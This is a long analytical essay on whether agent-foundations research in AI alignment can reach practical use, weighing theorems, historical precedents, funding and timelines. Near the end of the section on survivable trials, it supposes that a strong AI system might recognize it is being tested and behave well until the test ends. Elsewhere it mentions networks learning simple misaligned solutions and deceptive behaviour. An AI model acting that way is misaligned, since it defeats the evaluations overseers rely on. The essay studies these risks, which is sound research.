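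*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term "world model" is ambiguous. In the theorem, it means a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action.

The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent knows that a button lights a lamp 70 percent of the time, and an experimenter wants to learn that figure. The experimenter asks the agent to achieve either of two goals, and its first move shows which one it has chosen. One goal is for the lamp to light at most *k* times in 100 presses, and the other is for it to light more than *k* times. A perfect agent chooses "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 69 and "at most *k*" from 70 on, so the experimenter can infer the 70 percent from where the choice switches.

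The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that for every goal with up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate. The table gives this limit for the lamp, where *P* is 0.7.

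| Steps in the longest goals | Agent as good as the best | Half as good | A tenth as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 10,001 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals. But the guarantee is weak for rare events, as accidents often are. If something happens once in 1,000 tries, the model of a perfect agent with 101-step goals could still be off by 0.0045, more than four times the true probability.

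The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, that the agent sees the whole state, and that it can get from any state to any other. The last assumption excludes irreversible damage. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state. A second theorem in the original paper shows that agents with only immediate goals need no world model. They only have to pick the action that is more likely to work, and that choice doesn't reveal how likely the action is to work.

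Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, which has 2,000 probabilities to recover. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it fell at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

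This result mainly means that an agent cannot become generally capable in a world too complicated for it to learn. It also supplies a procedure for extracting the model, which could help people check a powerful agent's plans, but 20 states is very few compared with the 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels. And the theorem shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with it.

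### Concepts that carry over from one model to another

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, studied a question behind the diamond problem, which is when a concept in one model must also be present in another. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent can be worked out from Bob's, whatever Bob's may be. She can have it only if her latent meets two conditions:

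- **Mediation.** For someone who knows the latent, neither part of the world gives any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either part is enough by itself to determine the latent.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container nearly meets both conditions. Measuring any large portion of the gas gives the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about the molecules on one side by measuring those on the other.

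The proof uses the fact that Bob's latent must also satisfy mediation, so the two parts are independent once his latent is known. Each part determines Alice's latent, and both always give the same value. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Alice's latent must be fixed once Bob's is known. The conditions are also necessary, because Bob could use either part of the world as his latent, and Alice's latent must be recoverable from whichever he uses.

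The result still holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. On average, it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, mostly from coins that are almost fair. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

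If diamond is a natural latent, any better theory of physics that explains the same observations must contain enough information to identify it. That would be progress on Soares's problem. But many parts of the world have no natural latent, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the concept inside the new model. It also requires the two models to make the same predictions, whereas a new theory of physics usually changes some of them. Natural latents are a concept for now, but they could become a diagnosis if engineers could test whether a concept in an AI system meets the two conditions and use the result to predict whether it will survive retraining.

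### Shannon's chess paper

MIRI's case for this kind of research rests partly on history. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside. He was right, but part of his argument was that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Shannon described a program that could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. He estimated that there were about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, so no computer could run the program.

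Soares counts 46 years from Shannon's paper to IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in one game in 1996 and in a match in 1997. He argues that someone with only Poe's understanding could not have begun to write a practical chess program. He concludes that people who can't say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power probably lack some of the concepts needed for a practical solution.

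The chess case supports part of this argument. Deep Blue searched a tree of moves, stopping early and estimating the value of unfinished positions, and Shannon had suggested both shortcuts in the same paper. Later programmers added ways to skip hopeless lines of play, and IBM built special chips. The lag was also shorter than 46 years, because shops were selling chess computers by the late 1970s.

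But Shannon started with much more than agent foundations has. Ernst Zermelo had analysed chess mathematically in 1913, Turing had defined computation, and electronic computers were running. Most importantly, chess was already a well-defined problem, with exact rules and agreement on who has won, so Shannon had to find a method for solving it. The hard part of the diamond problem is defining it, and the chess case is no evidence that theorists can do that.

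### Turing, Church and Kolmogorov

Computation is a better precedent for finding a definition. In 1936 Church and Turing independently defined precisely what it means to calculate by following rules. Their definitions looked very different but were equivalent, which was strong evidence that they had found the right concept. Turing also showed that one machine could run any program, years before anyone built such a machine.

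In *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), Alex Altair of Dovetail relies heavily on Turing's example to explain why he doesn't plan experiments. He writes that Turing had considerable experience with computers and wanted to understand computation so that people could build better ones. But Turing's paper addressed a question in logic, whether a mechanical method could decide which statements have proofs, and the "computers" he described were people working with pencil and paper. Everyone had seen people calculate, so Turing could check his definition against a familiar activity.

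Agent foundations researchers can observe people and existing AI systems, but Altair writes that current AI systems don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. Computers also needed much that Turing's paper did not supply, such as reliable electronic switches and memory. Historians still disagree about how much the first computer designers took from the paper.

Soares's third precedent is Andrey Kolmogorov, who axiomatized probability theory in 1933. Before then, careful mathematicians could reach contradictory answers to the same question. For example, the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle can be a half, a third or a quarter, depending on how one chooses the chord. Kolmogorov's framework requires people to state a probability distribution first, which shows that the question was incomplete.

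Kolmogorov's axiomatization of probability shows that a formal theory can clear up a long-standing confusion. It doesn't show that practice has to wait for such a theory, since insurers had been using probability since the seventeenth century and astronomers since at least Gauss's time. Kolmogorov could also test his axioms against centuries of correct calculations, while agent foundations has no comparable set of solved cases.

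In the comments on his post, Soares offered a precedent closer to engineering. In the 1970s, programmers built expert systems from hand-written rules, until Judea Pearl and others gave them a principled way to reason with probabilities. A commenter answered that Pearl's methods quickly took over in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that expert systems dominated most others for decades until neural networks replaced them.

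### Mutual information and the search for the right concept

Wentworth's argument in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a proxy for a goal stops being a good proxy when people optimize for it. In a well-known story, a Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails it made produced tiny, useless ones. When planners rewarded weight instead, it produced lumps of steel. LQG designs had a similar fault, since they did better on the stated cost function but were less stable. Wentworth wants definitions that still work under heavy optimization, which he calls "True Names".

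His model is mutual information. Suppose a secret signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a device leaks its square by radio. A leaked 0 reveals the secret completely, and the mutual information between the secret and the leak is 0.92 bits. But their correlation is zero, so a designer who checked only the correlation would think the device was safe. If the mutual information were zero, no eavesdropper could learn anything about the secret from the leak by any method.

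A commenter replied that nobody can confirm that mutual information is zero. Two fair coins flipped three times each may both give heads, heads, tails. The mutual information estimated from those flips would be 0.92 bits, although the coins are independent. More data would shrink the error but never remove it. Wentworth answered that small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere. If a proxy is never wrong by more than a certain amount, optimizing it gives a result at most twice that amount worse than the true optimum. Designers can also reason from how they built a device instead of treating it as a black box.

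His answer is sound, but another commenter raised a more serious difficulty. A device's power use might reveal a random bit while its radio signal reveals whether the secret bit matches it. Each leak alone has zero mutual information with the secret, but an eavesdropper with both can work out the secret. The designer has the right concept, mutual information, but applies it to a model that doesn't account for both leaks together.

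The history of encryption also fits Wentworth's argument only in part. As he points out, people used the one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length, long before anyone could prove it secure. Shannon later proved that perfect secrecy requires a key with at least as much information as the message. That limit is useful, but keys that long are too inconvenient for most purposes. Ordinary internet encryption uses short keys, so an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could read the messages. It is secure only because the calculation would take too long. Most engineers therefore needed a definition of security that assumes an eavesdropper with limited computing power, rather than Shannon's.

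### Dovetail's precedents

Dovetail claims less than Soares and Wentworth do. It expects mostly qualitative results, so the precedents it cites are theories that changed what people tried to build but didn't specify exactly how to build it. The table also includes quantum computing, one of Altair's examples.

| Precedent | What it is meant to show | What people already knew | What later success needed |
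|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's *E* = *mc*² | Theory can reveal that something is possible | Radioactive materials gave off unexplained energy | The discovery of nuclear fission, and many experiments |
| Chaos theory | Theory can reveal that a goal is impractical | The equations for moving air | Computer simulations, in which Edward Lorenz noticed the effect in weather |
| Complexity theory | Rough classes of difficulty can guide engineers | Many working programs | Tests on real cases, since some "hard" problems are usually easy |
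| Quantum computing | Theory can come before the machine | Quantum mechanics, tested for decades | Hardware that keeps errors under control |

The first three support Dovetail's view that a theory can be useful without exact calculations, but they also show how much such theories depend on observation. Chaos theory can rule out a detailed weather forecast for a day next month only because meteorologists have measured how fast small errors grow. Complexity theory can mislead someone who relies on it alone. The program SATFC answered most of the FCC's channel-assignment questions in time, which complexity theory had given the FCC no reason to expect.

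Dovetail would like a similar result about AI. The group asks how good the future is likely to be in the long run if a system maximizes a measure of value that differs slightly from what people want. It says that many researchers' views on AI risk depend on the answer, although no theorem yet supports any particular answer.

Quantum computing is the closest match to Altair's account of agent foundations. He argues that researchers already know the basic laws, meaning the mathematics of computation and of learning algorithms, and need to work out their consequences for machines that don't exist yet. Quantum theorists did the same when they wrote algorithms for computers nobody had built. But they had an agreed mathematical description of those computers, while Altair says agent foundations is still looking for the right mathematical objects.

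## Whether agent foundations meets the conditions

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, assessed agent foundations, MIRI's attempt to describe ideal reasoning and decision-making completely in mathematics. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI a grant the year before. Dewey thought that if this research fully matured while few people worked on other approaches, it would have about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI in time. He lowered the figure to about 10 percent after allowing for the other approaches. He still favoured funding some of the research, partly because few other funders would. His reasons, and the replies from Nate Soares of MIRI, bear on several of the six conditions.

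### A performance measure that users accept

Alignment has no standard unit of measurement like the decibel. Engineers can record a system's behavior, but they have no agreed way to measure its goals.

One candidate is the rate of harmful actions. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute asks how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Testers can count such actions. But if a system does nothing harmful in 10,000 tests, they can be 95 percent confident only that its rate of harmful actions is below about 0.03 percent, which still allows up to 300,000 in a billion uses. Even that limit holds only if the system behaves in use as it does in tests. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks that do equally well in training can work in essentially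 different ways inside, and so behave differently in new situations.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes better techniques for training safer models and monitoring their outputs. These are clear improvements, but nobody can say how large they are. Gavin Leech, who co-writes an annual survey of safety research, wrote on his blog, gleech, that he could not give a number for how 2025's gains in safeguards compared with its gains in dangerous capabilities.

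Theorems in agent foundations bound precise quantities, such as a logical inductor's losses to traders or the error in a recovered world model, but no laboratory judges its AI systems by either. Some researchers hope to develop a measure by which AI systems could be judged. The learning-theoretic agenda, whose researchers include Vanessa Kosoy, seeks a theory of agents that covers both people and AI and defines what it means for two agents to be aligned. Shallow Review, a database that accompanies Leech's survey, lists three people working on the agenda.

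In most of the successful cases, users already had a measure before theorists started work. If theorists invent a measure for AI, they would first have to persuade the people who train AI systems to use it. The measure would also have to include everything those people need, and LQG's cost function left out some of what its own users needed.

### A model whose quantities can be measured

Many of the field's theorems describe an agent with beliefs, goals and actions. Actions are the easiest to find in an AI system, because programmers can log every command it sends. Richens and colleagues recovered an agent's beliefs about its surroundings from its choices, but only in a world of 20 states.

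Goals are much harder to identify in a trained network, which is a long list of numbers with no group of them marked as its goal. Soares himself has written that the first minds humanity makes will by default be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. A critic quoted this in the discussion below Altair's *Agent foundations* and asked what a theory of agents could predict about such systems. The critic added that people also look like agents in some ways and not in others, and that finding out which ways may be the most important thing the field could do.

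Dewey had a similar doubt. Much of his remaining hope that the theory would apply came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the machine learning of 2017. The leading systems are still trained neural networks, so by his reasoning the theory is now less likely to apply.

Researchers outside agent foundations are trying to make the measurements. Shallow Review counts the equivalent of 20 to 40 full-time researchers trying to read what a network believes even when its output is false, and about 30 studying the values of language models. If this work succeeds, theorists may be able to check whether a network has anything like the goals in their theorems.

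One prediction from a related theory has done fairly well. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that weighs every program that could have produced the data so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. A commenter on Altair's post had predicted that language models would come reasonably close to this ideal on sequences in their prompts, without special training. He reported that they apparently do, but called the evidence very loose. In 2017 Dewey had allowed that someone might describe a network as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, but doubted that the description would help anyone understand how networks fail, and the commenter's evidence doesn't settle whether it would.

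### Theories that start from trained networks

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues start from the network instead of an ideal agent. Developers mostly align AI by choosing what it learns from, such as examples of good answers or people's ratings of its answers. Dewey thought a similar approach more promising than MIRI's. The data shape the network's internal structure, which determines how it behaves in new situations. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare training to industrial chemistry, except that chemists know the properties of their product in advance.

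They draw on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. In this theory, different solutions to the same training problem compete. After *n* training examples, each solution has a penalty of roughly

$$F = n\,\ell + \lambda \log n$$

and the solution with the lower penalty is more probable. Here ℓ is the solution's average error per example. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures its complexity. A solution has a low λ if many small changes to the network's numbers leave its performance almost the same.

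Suppose a network could learn either the behaviour its developers intend or a simpler one they don't want. The intended solution's error is 0.01 lower per example, but its λ is 10 higher.

| Training examples | Penalty the intended solution saves through accuracy | Penalty it adds through complexity | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | Simple and unwanted |
| 9,100 | 91 | 91 | About equal |
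| 20,000 | 200 | 99 | Intended |

If the difference in error were only 0.0001, the intended solution would need about 1.4 million examples to catch up. If the training examples never distinguished between the two behaviours, more data would only increase the simple solution's advantage.

Developers can measure a network's error and estimate its λ, so this theory meets the condition better than agent foundations does. But its theorem describes Bayesian inference, in which solutions gain or lose probability as data arrive, while real training adjusts a network's parameters step by step and may not end at the most probable solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite experiments in which the theory was still a useful guide to how structure develops. They also consider the objections that alignment may not need such detailed understanding, or that nobody will be able to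 achieve it.

A developer also cannot use the formula to determine which of the two solutions is unwanted. Someone still has to define what counts as aligned, and agent foundations researchers are looking for that kind of definition. The two approaches compete for researchers and money, but a complete theory of alignment might need both.

### A procedure that available computers can run

Dewey looked for cases where a complete mathematical description of an AI system had helped someone design or fix such a system, and found none. The best-known such description is AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI had inspired their work, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI had in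 mind.

Soares answered that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using. He preferred the example of Bayesian probability, which researchers use to justify practical learning methods. He expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help in a similar way. Logical induction, published the year before this exchange, has not had that kind of influence so far.

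Dewey also worried that any approximation simple enough to run would lose the properties that made the theory attractive. The extended Kalman filter lost its proof of optimality but still worked, so an approximation can be useful without such properties. But NASA's engineers could compare the filter's estimates with the true position of a simulated spacecraft. A programmer who built a rough logical inductor could similarly compare its prices with statements that mathematicians later prove or disprove, but there are no known correct answers against which to check a rough version of an aligned agent.

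The method of Richens and colleagues runs, but at 20 states it is only a demonstration. The condition matters less if agent foundations supplies limits or concepts, as Dovetail expects. But Shannon's limit was useful because engineers could calculate it for their own channel and see how many decibels their system was from reaching it. The theorem that a general agent must contain a world model rules out general agents without one, but it doesn't give developers a comparable number.

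### A customer with an urgent need and the authority to adopt

Governments and AI companies want alignment research and are paying for it. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* quotes Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, as saying that progress on alignment was too slow compared with the pace of AI development. The institute launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced on 20 February 2026 that the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions.

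Some of the winners are theorists. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying mechanism design, the theory behind the spectrum auctions, to the rules under which AI systems operate. They also study "memory design", because an AI system, unlike a human bidder, can be made to forget things. The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. It might help developers steer a network away from simple, misaligned solutions like the one in the table. In its call for work on learning theory, the UK AI Security Institute asked whether theorists could predict how training data affect a network's numbers, and which training methods favour helpful over deceptive behaviour.

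All of this is theory, but little of it is agent foundations. One exception is Kosoy's agenda, whose funders include the AI Security Institute and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, both British public bodies. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000 to a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that works on a related subject, decision theory and game theory for advanced machine agents. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a single grant of $1,557,000 to Timaeus, where several of the researchers behind *You Are What You Eat* work. Funding for AI safety as a whole is growing fast. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $400 million in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026.

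Public support may not be steady. The UK AI Security Institute had planned to open a second round in summer 2026, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme that year as unlikely.

Only the companies that train AI systems, or a government that regulates them, have the authority to put a theorem into practice. Google DeepMind employs Richens and his colleagues, so at least one company has paid for such research. But no company has said that it trained or approved a major model based on a result from agent foundations. These customers have an urgent need, but so far they have spent mostly on other kinds of research.

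### People who know both the theory and the application

Dewey's doubts rested heavily on other people's judgement. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's own advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's papers. In several cases, some reviewers found the work novel and impressive, but the reviews overall suggested that the research had little potential to reduce AI risks compared with other technical work.

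Dewey took seriously the possibility that outsiders had missed the point of MIRI's work because MIRI was not a university and did not write like one. He did so because he had seen something similar in philosophy, where few professionals had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, though he thought it was a very significant step forward. But he knew philosophers who had studied that work closely and admired it, while the AI experts he knew who had studied MIRI's work most closely had doubts about it.

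An employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* gave a more favourable account, saying that many of the agent foundations team's ideas became foundational to discussions of agency in AI. The claim is plausible but, like most claims about the influence of concepts, hard to check. If it is true, the field has contributed concepts.

The field is also small. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on natural abstractions, the research programme behind natural latents, and gives the same range for the study of whether an agent that modifies itself will stay aligned. It counts 100 to 200 who take trained networks apart to see how they work. These figures are rough because each entry got only about two hours of work.

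Some people work on both theory and practice. Richens and his colleagues are at an AI company, and David Lorell, who co-wrote *Natural Latents*, also tests ideas in code. Altair spends his time reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems, and says he can't see how running machine learning software would help his current work. Nobody has yet turned a result from agent foundations into a working engineering tool, as Stanley Schmidt did with the Kalman filter at NASA.

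### Trials whose failures are survivable and informative

Altair describes his research as not really mathematics and not really science. Mathematicians can study any axioms they like, but his have to describe real agents. Scientists usually explain something they have observed, but he wants to understand powerful agents that don't exist yet. He wouldn't build one to learn from it, because he expects such agents to be deadly by default. If he is right, trial and error is unsafe here, which is when theory matters most.

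The critic in the discussion still insisted on experiments. Researchers can already study people and easily question AI systems. Without such tests, a theorist could prove correct theorems for years without finding out that they describe nothing real. The critic added that people remember elegant mathematics only when it turns out to be useful.

Another commenter answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that thought experiments and mathematics produced relativity, information theory and the Turing machine. The critic replied that such theories succeeded only because scientists checked them against observations and threw out the ones that failed. A third participant compared agent foundations to string theory, whose subject also can't be studied by experiment.

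In his replies, Altair says he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. But after a little over three years he has no theory ready to test, and he wouldn't be surprised to need a few more. He and the critic therefore disagree mainly about when testing should start. NASA's engineers were using Kalman's theory in a simulated spacecraft within two years, which is how they learned what a biased instrument would do to it.

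Dewey and Soares disagreed about what early failures would reveal. Dewey expected that if a lack of theory was dangerous, some informative failures would happen while AI systems were still weak, though he accepted that others might appear only in very capable ones. Soares agreed that a flawed system would most likely fail to work or be misaligned in an obvious way, but he worried that its developers would then be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. He compared early design mistakes to a decision made in the early 1970s for the C programming language, which marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. A carelessly written program can therefore run past the end of the text, and programmers were still repairing the resulting security holes more than forty years later.

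Nuclear physicists rehearsed a great deal before the first reactions and detonations, although Altair offers their work as a case of success without trial and error because they got these mostly right on the first try. Before the first self-sustaining chain reaction in 1942, Enrico Fermi's group built about 30 smaller piles of uranium and graphite and measured how far each fell short of sustaining a reaction. Bomb designers practised implosions without plutonium, and the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945, was a test. Later designers still made serious mistakes. The American Castle Bravo test of 1954 released about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

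Some of the earlier theories also had to work in their first full-scale use. The FCC could hold its incentive auction only once, and Apollo's navigators could not practise on a real Moon landing. Designers tested both methods in simulation first. None of the cases succeeded without some rehearsal of that kind, so they offer no precedent for a theory that goes untested until its first dangerous use.

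They do set a precedent for learning from smaller or simulated systems, if those resemble the real one closely enough. A small pile of uranium obeys the same physics as a large one, but a weak AI system may be a poor stand-in for a strong one. The strong system might recognize that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends.

### Cheaper proofs

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for years. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model solved ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Scientific American reports that, on the same day, researchers submitted two papers that proved the same result in quantum cryptography. Both papers credited another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, with the core ideas.

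AI could help agent foundations a good deal by letting theorists test ideas faster. Suppose a theorist proposes a weaker condition under which a concept carries over from one model to another. An AI system might prove that the condition is sufficient, or find a counterexample, in an afternoon instead of several weeks, so the theorist could try many more definitions. AI can also help earlier, in choosing what to prove. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes cases in which an algorithm formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with little human help.

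But a proof can't show that a definition fits real AI systems. LQG's optimality theorem was correct, and proving it faster would not have kept the simulated submarine from surfacing. Knowing that a theorem is true is also different from understanding why. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher whose open problem AI had solved writes that proofs used to provide both, and that computers have begun to separate them. Agent foundations needs understanding at least as much as it needs to know which theorems are true, because its researchers are still deciding which concepts to use.

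So far the field itself has few AI-assisted results. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a 2026 discussion, one of Lorell's collaborators says Lorell tries to hand work to language models at least once a day. The models are good at finding known facts and occasionally complete a proof that is technically dense but conceptually simple, but the collaborator found them almost always useless for anything novel. The pair were still testing the newest models, which were already better at what earlier ones did fairly well.

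*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, a post from October 2026, comes closest to an AI-assisted result. Its author developed the mathematics with substantial AI assistance. The post treats a person's present and future selves as players in a game, and introduces new kinds of equilibrium to explain how they can settle into a bad pattern even when the person values the future consistently. The subject is close to one of the problems embedded agents face, which is that their parts can work against one another. The post is a modest start compared with what AI has done elsewhere in mathematics.

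### Less time than most theories had

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. By the end of 2020, its leaders judged that the newer research had largely failed too. In 2023, MIRI shifted its priority to policy and communications and began seeking an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment research of any kind would advance fast enough to prevent human extinction.

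The following June, MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team would leave. The team's original sponsors, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had grown increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would yield significant results in time, because AI was advancing so quickly. MIRI praised the team's research and did not describe the theory as mistaken. The decision is therefore more evidence that the work was too slow than that the theory was wrong, though it came from the people who had believed in the work most.

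Some people disagreed, including a member of MIRI's staff who argued that research remained its main strength. In the discussion of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), a commenter wanted the theory kept ready for a time when AI systems could help develop it. Another asked what purpose a halt would serve if nobody used the extra time to solve the problem. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought its existence did some good.

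Team member Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the process leading to the split had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. A new organization, AFFINE, applied for funding on behalf of several former members and received relatively little.

In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AI would reach general human-level ability, and the median answer was nine years, or about 2032. The group is unusually worried about AI, though one member expected it to take 52 years. If the median is right, a theory published in 2026 has about six years to reach regular use. Wald's test and the Kalman filter may have reached regular use that quickly, but information theory, model predictive control and auction theory took longer.

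Older results in agent foundations have had more time to reach application, and AI may shorten the work between a theorem and a product. Lorell's collaborator reports that AI has dramatically sped up the pair's programming. But some of the delays in applying earlier theories came from waiting for evidence or for a customer, and faster programming would not have removed those.

### A verdict on each condition

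"Partly met" covers a wide range here, from a demonstration in a tiny simulated world to a government fund that pays for neighbouring research.

| Condition | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| A performance measure that users accept | Unmet | Developers adopt a measure of alignment that a theorem can optimize or bound |
| A model whose quantities can be measured | Partly met, in very small systems | Someone identifies a goal inside a large network and correctly predicts new behaviour from it |
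| A procedure that available computers can run | Partly met | A method from the theory works on an AI system that people use |
| A customer with an urgent need and the authority to adopt | Partly met | A company changes how it trains or approves a model because of a result |
| People who know both the theory and the application | Partly met | Someone brings a theorem into a laboratory's routine work |
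| Trials whose failures are survivable and informative | Unknown | Researchers learn whether failures in weaker AI systems predict failures in stronger ones |
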